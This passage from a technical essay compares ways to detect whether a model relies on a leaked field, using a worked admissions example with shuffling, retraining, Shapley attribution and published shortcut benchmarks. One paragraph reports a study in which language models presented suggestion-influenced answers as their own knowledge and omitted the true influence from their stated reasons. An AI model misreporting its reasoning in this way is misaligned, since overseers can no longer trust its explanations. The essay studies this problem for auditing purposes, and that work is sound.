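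If the university fits the weights to past decisions, the model will again learn the committee's habits, through 30 fields instead of one. It could instead set the weights by policy or fit them to later results. A reader who has already decided to admit an applicant may also score every item generously. The items together would then stand in for the overall rating, just as the ten answers in the autism data could stand in for the total score. Having different readers score different items, before anyone proposes a decision, would reduce this risk.

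The physics result suggests that such a model might reproduce past decisions poorly. That would be a failure if the aim were to forecast the committee's decisions. If the aim is to choose better than the committee did, we should expect the model to disagree with it, and only later results can show whether the model's choices are better.

### A test of legitimacy

These cases suggest that, before calling a model's reliance on a rating a fault, we should check whether the rating exists at prediction time, whether it is independent of the decision being predicted, and what the prediction is for. The first check is the easiest, and it is the part of Kaufman and colleagues' criterion that modellers apply most often. It would not have helped in the Harvard dispute, because every rating existed before the committee voted.

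A rating's independence depends on who produced it and what they knew. Harvard's overall rating was not independent, since the officers who gave it were stating in advance roughly how they would vote. The alumni interviewers' ratings were more independent, because alumni had no vote. If the person filling in a field would have written something else had they expected a different decision, the field is at least partly a record of the decision.

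A lack of independence matters for some purposes and not for others, as the table shows for the university's committee rating.

| Purpose of the model | Available in time? | Independent of what the model predicts? | Use the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort applications before the committee meets | No | No | No |
| Estimate the number of offers once ratings are in | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give a second opinion on the committee's judgement | Yes | No | No |
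| Predict how admitted students will do in their degree | Yes | Mostly, if examiners never see it | Yes, if it improves the prediction |

Because the rating is close to the admissions decision, it is useful for forecasting offers, but a second opinion based on it is worthless. A model that predicts degree results needs an extra check for the kind of bias alleged at Harvard, because a rating can predict those results well on average and still understate one group's chances. The university can compare the degree results of students from different groups who had the same rating. If one group consistently does better than its ratings predict, the model should not use the rating without correcting for this, even though the rating was available in time for the prediction and the examiners never saw it.

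## All the tests on one worked example

Suppose the university reduces each applicant's file to two numbers, the committee's rating $R$ and the file evidence $G$, which combines the grades and the essay. It rescales both to have mean 0 and variance 1, so a rating of 1 is one standard deviation above average. Both follow a bell curve. Their correlation is 0.8, because the committee read the file before it wrote the rating. The label $Y$ is the score the committee gives each applicant at its final vote, which is the rating plus noise $e$ of variance 0.1:

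$$Y = R + e$$

Once $R$ is known, $G$ does not improve the prediction, so a model trained on past files learns to output $R$ and ignore $G$. The university wants to use the model before the committee meets, when nobody has written a rating yet.

### The error under each test

The calculations need two facts. The variance of a sum or difference of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. And because the correlation is 0.8, the rating splits into a part that the file evidence predicts and an independent deviation $d$:

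$$R = 0.8G + d, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(d) = 1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

In the table, a prime marks a value that replaces the applicant's own. The error is the average of $(Y - \text{output})^2$.

| Test | Output | $Y$ minus output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files untouched | $R$ | $e$ | 0.10 |
| Rating shuffled | $R'$ | $R - R' + e$ | 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.10 |
| Rating redrawn given $G$ | $0.8G + d'$ | $d - d' + e$ | 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.82 |
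| Model retrained on $G$ alone | $0.8G$ | $d + e$ | 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.46 |
| In use, blank rating filled with the average | 0 | $R + e$ | 1 + 0.1 = 1.10 |

The last row shows the model's error in use, when every rating is blank. The model gives all applicants the same score, and its error is 1.10, the same as that of a model with no inputs. A model trained without the rating would have an error of 0.46. The leaky model's error is less than a quarter of that on held-out files (0.10), but more than twice as large in use.

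If the software instead stores a blank as 0 on the original 1-to-6 scale, and 0 is three standard deviations below average, every output is −3 and the error is 1.10 + 9 = 10.10. If the software fills the blank with the best guess from the file, $0.8G$, the model gives the same output as the retrained one, so the error is 0.46.

Shuffling, redrawing and retraining raise the error by 2.00, 0.72 and 0.36, as the formulas that Hooker and Mentch derived for linear models predict. With a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.8, redrawing and retraining would raise it by only about 0.20 and 0.10, though the error in use would still be 1.10. Hooker and Mentch suggest correcting for this by dividing by the appropriate quantity, which here is the variance of $d$ (0.36). Dividing the 0.72 from redrawing by this variance gives 2.00, the same increase as from shuffling. The correction is exact only for linear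 models.

### One applicant at a time

For a single applicant, raising $R$ by 1 raises the output by 1, and raising $G$ by 1 leaves it unchanged. Randomised profiles give the same weights, 1 for $R$ and 0 for $G$. Plotting the model's outputs against the file evidence $G$ would be misleading, because the two have a correlation of 0.8 even though the model never uses $G$.

With two fields, a Shapley value is an average over only two orders. In the interventional version, revealing $G$ never changes the expected output, so $G$ gets no credit and $R$ gets all of it. In the conditional version, revealing $G$ first moves the expected output from 0 to $0.8G$. Revealing it second changes nothing. The credits are

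$$\phi_G = \tfrac12(0.8G - 0) + \tfrac12(R - R) = 0.4G$$

$$\phi_R = \tfrac12(R - 0) + \tfrac12(R - 0.8G) = R - 0.4G$$

For an applicant with $G = 2$ and $R = 1$, the file evidence, which the model ignores, gets a credit of 0.8, and the rating, which determined the output, gets 0.2. Across all applicants, the rating still ranks first, but not by much. Its credits have a standard deviation of 0.72, compared with 0.40 for the file evidence.

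Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for two fields and explains where the half comes from. The conditional version in effect averages the credit $G$ should get under two causal stories. In the first, $G$ causes $R$, so $G$ should get $0.8G$ for its influence through the rating. In the second, $R$ causes $G$, so $G$ should get nothing. The first story is true at this university, since the committee wrote its ratings after reading the files. The credit of $0.4G$ is therefore wrong whether the auditor wants the evidence's direct effect on the model (0) or its total effect through the committee ($0.8G$).

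Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version is fundamentally unsound. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) is less critical of it, because conditional credit can reveal hidden dependencies. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also favours the interventional version. Its example has two yes-or-no fields, and the model copies one and ignores the other. If the fields agree 90% of the time and both are 1, the conditional version gives a credit of 0.3 to the copied field and 0.2 to the ignored one.

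Attribution has another weakness, which doesn't show up in a straight-line model. Suppose the output were $(R-1)^2$. The output is then 1 both for an applicant with $R = 2$ and at a baseline of $R = 0$. Integrated gradients divides up the total change, which is zero, so the rating gets no credit, yet raising it from 2 to 3 would raise the output from 1 to 4. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves more generally that users can't reliably infer whether the output is sensitive to a feature from methods that are complete (the credits add up to the total change) and linear (the credits for a sum of two models are the sums of their credits).

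A language model's stated reasons would be hard to verify from its outputs alone. With a correlation of 0.8, the rating and the file evidence fall on the same side of average for about 80% of applicants. A model that copied the rating could therefore justify most of its high scores by citing good grades and a good essay, and those explanations would fit the file.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) encounters the same problem with suggested answers. One simple rule is to infer that a model used a suggestion whenever its answer matches. This works fairly well for wrong suggestions, because a model rarely adopts one without being influenced. But when the answer and the suggestion agree, the rule can't distinguish influence from coincidence. Training models on the results of counterfactual tests made their own reports informative in those cases. Instructing them to credit only what had changed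 their answer was much less effective. In 32 of the 50 omissions the researchers examined, the model presented an influenced answer as its own knowledge.

### Adding a copy of the rating

Now suppose each file contains the rating twice, in the database and on a cover sheet, and the model gives each copy a weight of one half. Its outputs are the same as before. If the tester shuffles only the database copy, the output is $\tfrac12 R' + \tfrac12 R$, and the error is

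$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\tfrac12 R - \tfrac12 R'\big) + 0.1 = \tfrac14(1 + 1) + 0.1 = 0.60$$

So the increase in error from shuffling one copy falls from 2.00 to 0.50, although the model relies on the rating just as much. With five copies, shuffling one would give an error of 0.18. Raising one of the two copies by 1 changes the output by 0.5. Redrawing one copy given the other returns the original value, so the error stays at 0.10 and the correction by division is undefined (0 ÷ 0).

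Retraining without the database copy also leaves the error at 0.10. This is the most dangerous result, because the university could conclude that it has removed the leak without losing accuracy, when the new model has moved all its weight to the copy on the cover sheet. Before the committee meets, that copy is blank too, and the error is again 1.10. An imperfect copy keeps the error nearly as low in testing. If the chair's rating differs from $R$ by independent noise of variance 0.05, a model retrained on that rating and $G$ has an error of 0.14.

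Shuffling both copies together, so that each applicant gets both from the same other applicant, restores the error of 2.10. Retraining without either copy restores the error of 0.46. If the tester shuffles the two columns separately, the two wrong ratings partly cancel and the error is 1.60.

### A model that uses the rating only for close calls

The model described so far uses the rating in the same way for every applicant. Suppose instead that a model decides 80 of 100 applications from the grades and essay, and uses the rating only for the other 20, which are borderline. The tester changes every high rating to a low one and every low rating to a high one. This changes 18 of the 20 borderline decisions and none of the others, so the flip rate is 18% overall but 90% for borderline applicants.

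An audit of ten files chosen at random from the hundred would find no flips about one time in eight. The overall flip rate also depends on who applies. If 40 of next year's 100 applicants are borderline, the same model will have an overall rate of 36%, but the rate that matters to a borderline applicant is still 90%. The university can find the borderline files by running the model without the rating and picking those with scores near the cut-off, or those whose decisions vary between repeated runs.

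### Published comparisons on planted shortcuts

A search found no study that ran shuffling, retraining, editing, attribution and stated reasons on the same planted leak. The best comparison covers only attribution methods. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on image-text pairs using Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. In a dataset of 2,182 X-ray studies, they stamped a hospital marker on 6% of the images to indicate an abnormal result. The classifier followed the marker 97% of the time when it contradicted the other evidence. A second dataset used handwritten digits, with planted cues in the image or the text.

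Their own method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, searches for edits to the image and text that change the prediction, then uses the edited case as the baseline for splitting credit between image and text. They flagged a case if its split was unusual compared with a set of reference cases. The AUROC in the table measures how well this separated predictions that followed a planted cue from normal ones. The last column gives the overlap between the image area a method highlighted and the real marker, where 1 is perfect.

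| Method | AUROC, digits | AUROC, X-rays | Overlap with X-ray marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.84 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | not available |
| EAGLE | 0.808 | 0.995 | 0.07 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.14 |
| Input × gradient | 0.713 | 0.460 | 0.00 |
| MultiViz | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.15 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.08 |

Each group of test cases had at most 15 digits or 10 X-rays, so the top two methods are effectively tied. The advantage in locating the marker is much larger and probably real. It makes sense that searching for an edit that changes the prediction would find the marker, since such an edit is a counterfactual test.

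The result doesn't carry over to a committee's rating, because the detector looks for unusual cases. Few of the X-rays had the marker, but every past file has a rating, so relying on the rating would be the normal pattern. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) also compared its method with others on image classifiers with a shortcut planted at four rates. As a classifier came to rely on the shortcut, the credit each method gave to real concepts should have fallen along with the classifier's accuracy on clean images. Only the new method showed this consistently, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets.

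The SAP experiments in *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* are more useful for comparing different kinds of test. A shallow decision tree that had the planted columns in both training and test cases reached a macro-F1 of 1.0 on all five tasks, so the columns were sufficient on every task. On the two Avito tasks, integrated gradients also ranked the columns highly, but the main model's score didn't change. An auditor who had measured only sufficiency or attribution would have expected damage on those two tasks that didn't occur.

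Ewald and colleagues compared the widest range of loss-based tests, using simulated data without a leak. The data had five fields. The second was a noisy copy of the first, the fourth was a noisy copy of the third, and the outcome depended only on the fourth and fifth. In models that used one field at a time, the third, fourth and fifth were informative. Shuffling picked out the fourth and fifth but missed the third, presumably because the models relied on the fourth instead. For a linear model, shuffling also flagged the first two fields, which had nothing to do with the outcome. Their weights were 0.36 and −0.36, so their effects cancelled until shuffling broke the link between them. Redrawing and retraining picked out only the fifth field, although the outcome also depended on the fourth. The third field could stand in for the fourth almost perfectly, just as the cover sheet stands in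 for the database.

### What each method needs and how it fails

| Method | What it needs | Question it answers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance check | Records of who filled in each field, and when | Does the field exist at prediction time? | Databases overwrite old values, and timestamps can mislead |
| Field on its own | Labelled files | Is the field sufficient? | Legitimate fields can score high, and leaks spread over several fields can score low |
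| Shuffling | Labelled held-out files and a model to run | Does this model's accuracy depend on the field? | Creates impossible files, and understates reliance if there are copies |
| Redrawing | The same, plus a model of the field given the others | Does this model gain from what only this field contains? | Falls towards zero when other fields predict this one |
| Retraining | The training data and method | How well can a model do without the field? | Copies take over, and the result doesn't describe the current model |
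| Time cutoff | Timestamped scores and events | Does the model work when people need it? | Also changes the mix of cases and the amount of data |
| Counterfactual edit | A model to run | Does the output change with the field? | Averages hide reliance limited to a few cases, and edits can contradict the file |
| Randomised profiles | A model to run and invented cases | How much weight does each field get? | Weights depend on the chosen values and can miss interactions |
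| Attribution | Gradients or many runs | Which fields moved this output? | Copies split the credit, and scores depend on the baseline and version |
| Stated reasons | Explanations or reasoning traces | Does the model acknowledge the field? | Explanations omit fields that matter and cite fields that don't |

### An order for running them

*bioLeak* (2026), a software package for detecting leakage in biomedical models, combines several diagnostics because none of them is specific to leakage in every setting. The order of the tests also matters, since a quick early test can make a slow later one unnecessary.

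1. Write down what the prediction is for and when the university needs it, then check when each field becomes available. In the worked example, this rules out the rating before anyone has run the model.

2. Look for copies. Score every field on its own, then see how well the other fields, alone and together, predict the suspect one. Decide which of them are copies and which are legitimate evidence, as $G$ is here, and treat the copies as a group from then on. If there is no suspect yet, an attribution ranking can supply some.

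3. Run the model on files as they will look in use, and compare it with a model retrained without the whole group. In the example, the errors are 1.10 and 0.46. The university should switch to the retrained model, and it doesn't need to know how much the old one relied on the rating.

4. If the rating will be available in use, or the university can't retrain the model, measure reliance directly. Edit all the copies together, repeat each run if the outputs vary, and report borderline cases separately. If there are labels, shuffle the group as well to see the effect on accuracy.

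5. Read the stated reasons last, starting with the files whose decisions changed after the edits, since these show how often the model admits to using the rating.
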